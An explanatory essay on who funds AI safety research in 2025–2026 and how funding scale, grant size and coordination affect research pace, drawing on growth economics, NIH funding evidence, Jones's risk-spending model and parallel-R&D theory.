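# How funding scale and coordination affect the pace of AI safety research

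## Who funds AI safety research, and on what scale?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is technical work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Researchers judge a system's risks by running evaluations, which test what it can do or tends to do. For example, they might test whether a model can break into a computer network without help. All of this work depends on shared infrastructure, meaning the tools, datasets, test suites, computing power and model access that many research groups use.

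AI safety researchers work in universities, non-profit organisations, government institutes and AI companies. For years a few small funders paid for most of the research outside the companies, and estimates put the whole field's spending in 2017 at about $9 million. The largest funder outside the companies alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The practical question is whether such large, coordinated investment moves the field faster than many small grants would.

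### Total, grant size and coordination

People discussing "scaling up" AI safety funding often conflate total spending, grant size and coordination. Total spending is what all funders pay out in a given period. Grant size is how much one team receives at a time. The same budget can go to a few teams in large grants (concentrated funding) or to many teams in small ones (dispersed funding). Coordination is the degree to which funders or researchers consider what the others will do when making their own choices, whether through a common plan, pooled money or shared information.

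Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. The team spread the money over more than 200 grants, so the large total came from modest grants averaging less than $800,000. The team was helped by a detailed request for proposals it issued that year, which invited applications in several priority research directions. The request gave the funding a common plan, but a single funder's plan is a weaker kind of coordination than an agreement among several funders.

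Funders can also coordinate on a much smaller budget. Lightcone Commons, which its organiser Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, is a pooled fund in which several donors put money into one selection process and part-time evaluators recommend how to divide it. Its first round should pay out about $45 million. A very large grant needs no coordination among funders, since one rich donor can decide on it alone.

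### The growth of outside funding

Coefficient Giving spent an estimated $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributed technology investor Jaan Tallinn's money, spent about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, spent about $4 million. Together the three spent about $80 million, or slightly less after subtracting Coefficient's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund.

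Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, mentoring and other efforts to bring people into the field). Coefficient's own totals use a wider definition than the 2023 figure, so the difference between 2023 and 2024 does not measure growth. The organisation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

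Even Coefficient Giving did not clearly foresee this. In March 2026 it still warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because it would prioritise long-term growth over growth that year if the two conflicted. By September it saw a need for urgency, mainly because its staff had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years and expected a wave of new philanthropic money that organisations should prepare for. It argued that a dollar today is worth more to organisations than a dollar in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

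These figures are commitments, and many run over several years. Coefficient's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. Much of the research funded by a billion dollars committed in 2026 will therefore take place in 2027 or later. The totals also come from Coefficient itself, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that the public grants database omits several of the largest awards, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation.

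Grant size has risen along with total spending. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has made for work on global catastrophic risks date from 2026. New pooled funds also appeared that year, so if a burst of good results followed in 2027, observers could not tell from the results alone whether higher spending, larger grants, or pooled funding had produced them.

Manifund, an online platform where donors fund public proposals, keeps a running list of the other funders. The table shows the nine it expected, as of 1 November, to move $20 million or more in 2026.

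| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | 232 | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | – | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30M | – | $100M |
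| Astralis Foundation | UK and Swedish foundation with a pooled fund | – | – | $100M |
| SFF | Selection process for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | 88 | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Pooled fund | $0 | 0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | – | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | 27 | $20M |

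The 2026 column adds up to roughly $1.8 billion, compared with about $560 million for 2025, but neither total is very reliable. Money that one funder gives through another can be counted more than once, and the quality of the evidence varies widely between rows. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare. The Astralis figure comes from a job advertisement, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund figure comes from private correspondence. Manifund estimated the Schmidt figure because the foundation had published no totals for its 2026 calls. Manifund also calculated the $409 million for Coefficient, by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one of which is a general fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient itself reports $351 million.

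Such estimates go out of date quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, gave a competing estimate of $250–600 million a year for Western philanthropy for AI safety and expected the total to pass $1 billion the following year. The upper end of that range fits 2025 fairly well, but Coefficient alone expects to commit more than $600 million in 2026.

The list is more informative about grant size, where the differences are too large to be explained by bookkeeping. Dividing each funder's 2025 total by its number of grants gives an average of about $1.8 million for Coefficient, $390,000 for SFF and $370,000 for Schmidt Sciences. Manifund's own platform moved some $6 million to 144 projects, an average of around $41,000. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began to make grants at scale in 2026, gives even smaller grants. Its two main programmes have given $9.15 million in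 1,276 grants, or about $7,000 each. Dispersed funding has thus continued alongside billion-dollar budgets, and some of the large funders pay for it. Coefficient, for example, transferred its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot in September 2026, with a grant to support it.

### Companies and governments

The table omits the safety teams inside AI companies, which may account for a large share of the field's work. Most of the companies do not disclose what they spend on these teams, so outsiders have to guess. One estimate for 2023, which is close to useless as a guide to 2026, put the total for four companies at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It came from multiplying a range for the number of safety researchers at each company (10 to 40 at Anthropic, 5 to 20 each at OpenAI and DeepMind, 5 to 15 at the start-up Conjecture) by a typical salary,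 then doubling the result to allow for taxes, offices and computing. Every input was uncertain. The doubling was based on the accounts of two non-profits, and a company that trains the largest models probably spends far more on computing per researcher than they do.

Company money for outside researchers is easier to see, and until recently there was little of it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a joint AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners in late 2023. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives the fund's total as just over $10 million. Coefficient commits that much in less than a week at its 2026 rate. Manifund found no new AI Safety Fund grantees for 2026 and judged that the fund was winding down. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia made a larger commitment, promising computing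 power for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia values this at $250 million over five years, but researchers cannot use it to pay salaries.

Governments began funding safety research at about the same time as the companies set up their fund. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which now runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million. In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Coefficient. Through a newer programme called AI Forge, the foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fund university work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. The programme's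 current call offers awards of about $1.5 million over one year.

Some funding schemes mix public, corporate and philanthropic money, so the field cannot be divided cleanly by source. A call for research on the safety of interacting AI agents, which closed in August 2026, offered up to $10 million from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government agency. The call also shows that funders in different sectors can coordinate on sums that any one of the larger partners could have provided alone.

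### The OpenAI Foundation's pledges

The OpenAI Foundation could in principle become the largest funder in the table. It is the non-profit that kept a large stake in OpenAI when the company adopted a for-profit structure in October 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which values its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That is more than the Gates Foundation's assets, although almost all of it is OpenAI shares and rights to shares.

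The Associated Press (2025) reported that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", with no timetable. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (March 2026) reported the plan for the first year. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) gives the amount as "at least $1 billion over the next year", spread over life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience and other programmes. The Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides AI resilience into protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and AI model safety, of which only AI model safety is plainly AI safety research.

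Most of the grants the OpenAI Foundation has published are for work other than safety research. Its tax filing records about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations in 2025. The Foundation says it awarded $40.5 million to 208 community groups that December, so little or nothing can have been left for safety research. In September 2026, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. On 1 October, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced $50 million for 163 community non-profits. The Rockefeller Foundation has also announced a joint $50 million programme with the OpenAI Foundation on city services.

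The Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. That sum covers bio-resilience, cybersecurity and young people as well as model safety. According to Manifund, the Foundation had still not published a list of the grants by 1 November. Manifund's figure of $250 million for 2026 is therefore an estimate, and it is nearly twice the only sum the Foundation has named.

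By late September the Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. In early December the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The Foundation counts approved grant agreements towards its one-year goal, so it appears to have met that goal. It remains unknown how much of the $1 billion will pay for alignment, interpretability or evaluation.

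### China as a contrast

China has enough private wealth to support AI safety research, but almost none of it goes to the field. ChinaTalk cites a Forbes count of 539 Chinese billionaires, worth a combined $2.2 trillion, and observes that one or two of them could fund a sizeable group of independent safety organisations. None has done so, which the newsletter attributes mainly to the rules and habits of Chinese philanthropy. The 2016 Charity Law places charitable work under Communist Party leadership and favours causes the state already approves, so donors give to health and education. The sector is also small. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

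In China, safety research has become a task of the state. The largest institutions doing it, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are government bodies or have government backing. Safety competes with their other missions, including developing more capable models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's self-described counterpart to other governments' safety institutes, began in February 2025 as a network of people already employed by universities and state institutes, with no separate budget or staff.

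ChinaTalk argues that such a system has less room for young researchers who want to spend years on an idea that neither the state nor a leading company yet considers important. The argument is plausible but rests largely on the author's experience and conversations in Beijing, and the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of funding. It does suggest that a country can have central direction without having plentiful independent money. Foreign donors cannot easily supply that money either, because a second 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. Over the following years, many Chinese non-profits went from receiving 80–90% of their funds from abroad to 80–90% from domestic sources.

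## How does extra money become faster research?

Money speeds up research when it pays for people, equipment and computing power that researchers would otherwise lack. The pace of research is the rate at which a field produces usable results, such as an interpretability method that other teams can apply or an evaluation that reliably detects a dangerous capability. A field's pace can be fast or slow regardless of how much it has already learned.

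Safety research can also speed up and still fall behind AI capabilities, as it would if safety researchers doubled their pace while developers tripled the rate at which their models improve.

### The idea-production equation

Economists who study growth often describe research with an equation for the production of ideas:

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ

Here A is the stock of results and dA/dt is the pace. S is the real research input, meaning the people, equipment and computing at work in a given year after adjusting for prices. θ is the general productivity of the field, which better tools or a better choice of projects would raise.

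The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace of research changes when more people work at the same time. Doubling the input doubles the pace if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, usually because some teams duplicate the work of others. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, though only one of them needed to succeed (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Some duplication is still useful, because a second team may find an error in the first team's result.

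The exponent φ (phi) describes how past results affect the pace of new ones. A positive φ means that earlier work makes later work easier, for example by supplying methods and tools. With φ at 0.5, doubling the stock of results raises the pace by 41%. A negative φ means that later work is harder because earlier researchers already made the easier discoveries. With φ at −0.5, the same doubling cuts the pace by 29%.

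Many growth models of the early 1990s in effect set φ to 1, so a constant number of researchers would expand knowledge by a constant percentage every year, and adding researchers would permanently raise that percentage. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified model. When φ is below 1, a one-off increase in research input speeds up research immediately and leaves the field with more knowledge than it would have had, but does not permanently raise the percentage growth rate. A funder concerned about the next few years will care mostly about the immediate speed-up.

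Later measurements support Jones's criticism. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The 2017 working-paper version estimated that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

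Their measure of research productivity is percentage growth per researcher, which can fall even when past results help new research. Their estimates for chips imply a φ of about 0.8, so each advance made the next one easier, but not enough for a constant number of researchers to sustain the same percentage growth. The implied φ for the American economy as a whole is about −2.4. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the interpretation, suggesting that ideas may have become harder to sell.

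Neither value of φ can be applied to AI safety, because the field has no agreed unit for measuring its results. The field is young and may still have easy discoveries left, or its hardest problems may appear only as AI systems become more capable.

### What a sixfold increase might buy

Suppose spending on AI safety research rises sixfold, roughly the increase in Coefficient Giving's commitments between 2024 and 2026, while salaries and other input prices rise by 30%. Real input then rises to about 4.6 times its earlier level (6 ÷ 1.3). The table shows the immediate effect on the pace of research, before the growing stock of results begins to affect it.

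| λ | Pace compared with before | Results per dollar compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 times | 77% |
| 0.75 | 3.1 times | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 times | 36% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 times | 24% |

The last column gives the average return per dollar. The marginal return, which is the extra result from the next dollar, equals that average multiplied by λ. If λ is 0.5, the next dollar buys half as much as the average dollar.

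Nobody has measured λ for AI safety. Bloom and colleagues report no consensus on its value in other fields either. They set it to 1 in their main calculations and tried 0.75 as a check, which reduced the estimated annual fall in American research productivity from 5.3% to 4.1%. They also mention a suggestion that λ could exceed 1 if researchers benefit from a larger network.

AI safety may be at a disadvantage here because its funding has grown so quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplicated work and a shortage of talent could matter more when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. An estimate of λ from decades of slow growth might therefore be too optimistic for a field whose largest outside funder has multiplied its giving in two years.

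When λ is low, spending a budget faster produces fewer results. If λ is 0.5, φ is zero and prices are constant, a budget spread evenly over four years produces twice as many results as the same budget spent in one year, but researchers finish some of them three years later. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years may reasonably accept fewer results to get them sooner.

The sixfold increase also applies to only one funder, whereas S covers the whole field, including the safety teams inside AI companies. If the funder had paid for a third of all the work and other spending stayed the same, total spending would rise to only about 2.7 times its earlier level. With the same 30% rise in prices and λ at 0.5, the pace would rise by about 43%.

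Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could hire. Under this method, paying the same people more adds nothing to research input. It also gives less weight to less talented recruits, on the assumption that they earn less. But pay may be a poor guide to talent in AI safety, where non-profits, universities and AI companies offer very different salaries for similar skills.

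The equation has no separate terms for grant size or coordination. Coordination would help mainly by reducing duplication, since funders who know what others support can avoid paying for the same project twice. Shared infrastructure would help mainly through θ, because a good tool makes every team that uses it more productive. When λ is below 1, the equation also gives the first dollars the highest return, so it doesn't account for projects that produce nothing below a minimum scale.

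### Steps that have to happen in order

Even without duplication, more people cannot speed up some work. Suppose a project takes a small team 50 weeks. Forty of those weeks go to tasks the team can divide among its members, such as running separate experiments. The other ten go to steps that must happen in order, such as training a model and waiting for the first results before designing the next test.

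With ten times the staff, the divisible work takes four weeks and the sequential work still takes ten. The project finishes in 14 weeks, about 3.6 times faster than before. A hundred times the staff would shorten it to 10.4 weeks, or 4.8 times faster. Adding more people could never make it more than five times faster, because the sequential work would still take ten weeks.

If a share q of the work is sequential and the staff grows to n times its size, the project runs 1 / (q + (1 − q)/n) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with more processors. The formula overestimates the speedup for large teams, since it assumes that new staff need no training and that nobody spends more time in meetings.

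The limit applies to a single project. A funder can still pay for ten projects at once and get ten results in the time of one, as long as the projects don't depend on each other. More money can therefore greatly increase a field's annual output without answering any particular question sooner. This matters when a company is about to release a model and needs to know whether a specific safeguard works. It is less of a problem when researchers do not yet know which of many approaches is promising, because they can try several at once.

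### People, computing power and model access

The equation treats research input as a single quantity, but AI safety research requires several inputs together. Suppose a laboratory has 20 researchers and enough computing power for 25. If a donor pays for 20 more researchers and nothing else, the laboratory can put only five of them fully to work, and its output rises by about a quarter. If the donor also doubles the computing power, output can double. Economists call inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable.

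Real laboratories can adapt more than this example allows. When computing power runs short, researchers can study smaller models, share equipment or turn to theoretical work. These substitutes help at first but become less adequate as the shortage grows, and some questions are about behaviour that only large models show.

Model access is harder to buy than staff or computing power. Many interpretability methods require a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or the internal signals it produces while running. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse to share them with outside researchers, whatever their budgets. Those researchers can study models with public weights instead, but they need further evidence before applying their findings to the private ones. Evaluators who want to influence a release also need access early enough for the company to act on what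 they find.

The scarcest input differs between teams. A university group may have capable students but too little computing power, while a well-funded non-profit may have money for both but too few experienced people to supervise new staff. The computing power Nvidia has promised British researchers will help the university group more than the non-profit. If AI systems take over part of the research, staff may become less scarce and computing power scarcer.

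A funder can therefore misjudge the return on a grant by looking at only one input. The first million dollars of computing power may allow stalled projects to proceed, while the computing power bought with the next million may go unused until the laboratory hires more people. Disappointing results from the second million would not mean that the field had run out of useful projects.

### Evidence from medical research

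Funders tend to choose fields that already look promising, so comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones cannot show whether money raises output. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research.

Committees of scientists score the applications. Most NIH institutes cover a disease or a part of the body, and each funds its applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off may be almost equally good, but only those above it get money. Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off and expected about half of them to succeed. If more than half of these applications from one research area succeeded, that area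 had received a windfall.

They defined a research area as a disease studied with a particular kind of science, and followed each area year by year from 1980 to 2005, which gave 14,085 observations. The windfalls looked random, because an area's windfall in one year did not predict its windfalls in the previous or following year, or how much money it received for applications far from the cut-off.

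An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies in related work, or roughly one patent for every two or three grants. The count includes patents that did not cite NIH-funded research directly, to test whether public money had merely displaced work that companies would have done anyway. If it had fully displaced that work, the total would not have changed.

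The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.37 and a conventional 95% interval from about zero to 5.3 patents. A simpler comparison, which used ordinary differences in funding instead of windfalls, gave a more precise estimate of 3.6 patents, but it is more vulnerable to bias if NIH favoured promising areas. Most of the other versions of the analysis that Azoulay and colleagues tried also gave positive effects, so a true effect of zero is unlikely.

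The windfall estimate implies that 10% more funding for an area produces about 4.4% more patents. This elasticity of 0.44 is a similar measure to λ, but it describes one research area at a time, with the rest of medicine unchanged. The same study's other methods gave figures from about 0.5 to almost 0.9. The study is unusually careful, but its estimates still vary enough to make a large difference to a funder planning a sixfold increase.

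The extra money also led to patents outside the disease area it was meant for. In separate estimates, $10 million led to 1.4 additional patents associated mainly with that area and 2.2 associated mainly with others. Funders who judge a grant only by results in its intended area may miss much of its value. Similarly, an AI safety grant might pay for an interpretability tool that evaluators later adopt.

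Three things limit the comparison with AI safety. NIH had a queue of applications from established laboratories that could begin as soon as the money arrived, whereas a young field may first have to train its researchers. The windfalls were also unexpected, so the estimate leaves out scientists who change fields because they expect better funding, an effect that could be large in AI safety. Azoulay and colleagues also counted patents regardless of how long they took to appear, so their result is good evidence that money increases output but weak evidence about how soon it does.

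### How much spending would be worthwhile?

Economists can also start from the harm that research might prevent. Charles Jones, who helped develop the idea-production equation, asks in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) what share of its income a society should spend to make human extinction from AI less likely.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. After a period of about ten years, the catastrophe either happens or does not. Spending more leaves less to enjoy in the meantime but improves the chance of having a future. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

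s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of annual consumption. Jones begins with cautious numbers: 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, which corresponds to the $10 million that American agencies commonly use. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so a society should spend nearly 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

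The full model lets effectiveness change with the amount spent. The risk remaining after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − m)·δ₀ + m·δ₀·e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, m is the share of the risk that money can remove at all, and α determines how quickly spending removes it. Jones sets α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if a country spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. His baseline answer is half. He also assumes that the initial risk is 1% and that half of it is removable.

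With these values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with other values for the main assumptions. The best policy averaged 8.1% of GDP, and about 65% of the simulations justified spending at least 1%. None of these figures counts the welfare of future generations. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). Manifund's list of the larger AI safety funders adds up to about $1.8 billion for 2026.

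The best amount in a third of the simulations was zero. In those cases the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. As an approximation, a society should spend nothing when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of income. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best amount would fall from 15.8% of GDP to nothing.

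Jones had no data from which to estimate ξ. In the simulations he drew it uniformly from between 0 and 0.99, so the high average partly reflects that choice. The model also leaves out the research process, so money in it reduces the risk directly, whether or not researchers duplicate one another's work, wait for earlier results or lack access to the AI models they need to study.

The baseline percentage is also hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. Spending in the baseline lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, this reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. Yet with an average GDP per person of about $85,000, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The March 2025 draft appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of cost are counted and the other baseline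 values stay the same, the first dollar is worth spending only if a year's GDP would eliminate about 80% of the removable risk.

The first billion dollars may achieve far more than an average billion out of a year's GDP, so the case for budgets of today's size does not depend on these percentages. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about three in ten million, even counting only the roughly 340 million people in the United States. Nobody has measured whether a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk that much.

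## When does one large programme beat many small grants?

A funder with $20 million for AI safety research could give it all to one team or give $1 million each to twenty teams. The idea-production equation has no term for grant size, so it can't be used to choose between these options. One large programme does better when the work requires a minimum scale or when several pieces of it have to fit together. Many small grants do better when nobody knows which approach will work and the approaches can fail for different reasons.

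### Minimum scale and fixed costs

A project is indivisible if it yields little or nothing below a minimum scale. Suppose a test of a new safeguard needs a computing cluster and a staff of engineers that together cost $20 million. Twenty teams with $1 million each could not run the test unless they pooled their money and in effect became one programme.

Fixed costs, which an organisation pays whatever its size, also favour large grants. An AI company might insist on expensive security before it lets outsiders study an unreleased model. If the security costs $2 million per organisation, ten organisations sharing $50 million would have $30 million left for research, while a single organisation would have $48 million. If the security costs only $200,000, the gap shrinks from $18 million to $1.8 million. The ten organisations might also rent one secure facility together, which would save much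 of the money without a merger.

### Investments that are worth more together

Whole investments can be complements, just as researchers and computing power are. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, used this idea to explain why firms moving from mass production to the flexible production of many goods were changing their equipment and organisation at the same time. Flexible machines make frequent product changes cheaper, and are most useful to firms that make such changes often. A manager who considered each change separately might reject them all, even if making them together would be profitable. Milgrom and Roberts therefore chose a mathematical method that does not assume firms adjust in small, smooth steps.

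Research funders can face the same problem. Imagine that funder A could pay for an interpretability tool that detects hidden flaws in AI models, and funder B could pay for a dataset of models with known flaws to test it on. Either project alone is worth 1, and the two together are worth 5. Each costs 2. Suppose both funders value the field's results in full, whoever pays for them, but each counts only its own costs.

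| | B pays for the dataset | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays for the tool** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 1, B gains 1 |
| **A does not pay** | A gains 1, B loses 1 | A and B gain nothing |

If A expects B to do nothing, the tool would cost A 2 and bring in only 1, so A does nothing either. If A expects B to pay, the tool would add 4 to the value of the results, so A pays too. The same is true for B. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both pay and one in which neither does. In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) define a coordination failure as an outcome like the second, in which everyone could gain if they all changed strategy, but no one gains by changing alone.

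The failure is fairly easy to avoid in this example. A does better by paying whenever it thinks B is more than one-third likely to pay. If A pays first and announces it, B gains by paying too. A single funder with a budget of 4 could also buy both parts for a net gain of 1, and could use two separate grants to do it. Complementarity is therefore mainly an argument for coordination, and it favours one large grant only when the people building the parts have to work closely together.

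An announcement is not enough if the funders care about different things. If each valued less than half of the field's results, adding the second part would be worth less to either of them than the 2 it costs, and each would prefer to let the other pay. They would then need a binding agreement. In a later proposal to the US National Science Foundation for research on such problems, Milgrom suggested that strong complementarities can sometimes help an organisation design a more centralised solution.

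Sometimes no team exists to build the missing part. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, describes basic problems "that no one owns". Better communication between existing funders would not provide that team, because someone has to start the organisation before anyone can fund it.

### Many attempts under uncertainty

The classic argument for many small projects comes from military research. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) asked when the US Air Force should pay several teams to pursue the same goal in different ways. He thought this was most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

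AI alignment seems to meet the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the project. A theorist may need only a salary to try out an idea, but a test on a large model can be expensive from the start.

Suppose that a budget will pay for either one large project with a 30% chance of success or ten small ones with a 5% chance each. If the small projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

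1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40%

The funder should choose the small projects if one success is enough and a small project's success is worth as much as the large one's. This advantage depends heavily on each small project having a 5% chance of success. If the chance were below 3.5%, the large project would be better. When a funder splits a project that needs to be done as a whole into ten pieces, the chance of each may well fall far below that.

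Each additional project also adds less to the chance of success. The first adds five percentage points, but the tenth adds only about three, because an earlier project may already have succeeded. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* models the same trade-off among competing firms. Some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the odds of success, but firms that can freely enter the race may produce too much of it.

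In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) considered cases where success is not all-or-nothing. The main uncertainty is instead how valuable a result will be, and a few results are worth far more than the rest. Even in these cases, the best number of attempts falls as each one becomes more expensive. A funder might therefore back dozens of theoretical ideas but only a few experiments that need a lot of computing power.

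### When projects share an error

The 40% figure holds only if the ten projects have nothing important in common, but they may all rest on one assumption. For example, ten teams might each develop a different way to reward an AI system for honest answers, and all ten would fail if the human judges could not tell which answers were honest.

Suppose there is an even chance that the common approach is unsound, in which case every project fails. If it is sound, each project has a 10% chance. Any single project still succeeds 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one success is now

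0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.10)^10] = 33%

The ten small projects' 33% chance of at least one success is barely better than the large project's 30%. Adding more projects that share the doubtful assumption has limited benefit. Twenty would have a 44% chance, compared with 64% for twenty independent projects, and no number of them could exceed 50%. A funder would do better to vary the approaches. If five of the original ten projects used a second approach, with an independent 50% chance of being sound, the chance of at least one success would rise from 33% to 37% at no extra cost.

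Funding separate teams does not ensure that their ideas differ. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), point out that the possible strategies for attacking a scientific problem are often public knowledge, like the problem itself, so teams that have never met may choose the same one. A funder who wants variety has to compare applications with one another as well as judge each on its merits. The large project may also rest on a doubtful assumption, but its 30% already includes that risk.

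### Staged grants, programme managers and focused research organisations

A funder can start with many projects and concentrate its money later. Suppose exactly one of ten approaches would work, and developing any of them fully costs $10 million. With $20 million, a funder could develop two chosen at random and have a 20% chance of including the right one. It could instead spend $10 million on ten small pilot studies and the rest on whichever approach looks best. The pilots are worthwhile if they lead the funder to the right approach more than 20% of the time. If they reveal nothing, its chance of success falls to 10%. Nelson argues more generally in his memorandum that parallel research can be a very good strategy if early work greatly reduces the uncertainty.

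Funders can also appoint a programme manager, as DARPA does, to recruit several teams for parts of one plan and redirect their work as results come in. ARIA has a similar arrangement for AI safety in its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists separate teams in the programme working on category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification (proving that software meets a specification) and the integration of AI into society. Such a programme can make complementary parts fit together without putting everyone in one organisation, but a mistake in the manager's plan affects all the teams.

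A focused research organisation (FRO) is a temporary non-profit that builds a particular tool or dataset for other researchers to use. Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues proposed the model in *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (*Nature*, 2022). They suggested budgets of $20 million to $100 million over about five years, with milestones fixed in advance, such as a tenfold improvement in the resolution of a measuring system. Such projects often go undone, according to the Federation of American Scientists, because universities give researchers little reason to join large teams or do work that may not lead to publications, and companies cannot profit from something they give away.

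Two of the model's inventors went on to run Convergent Research, which had launched almost a dozen FROs by 2025. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick say they looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. At first they copied DARPA's practice of writing specific numerical goals into contracts, but they found that nobody could forecast the right milestones years ahead. They now keep a fixed long-term aim and revise the near-term goals several times a year. They also want to start more projects with just enough money to attempt the first difficult steps, to find out whether a full-sized organisation is practical.

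Marblestone and Gamick do not recommend the model for most research. They estimate that perhaps 100 to 200 missing capabilities across all of science would suit it. They are also judging a model they created, and they do not compare its results with what ordinary grants would have achieved with the same money.

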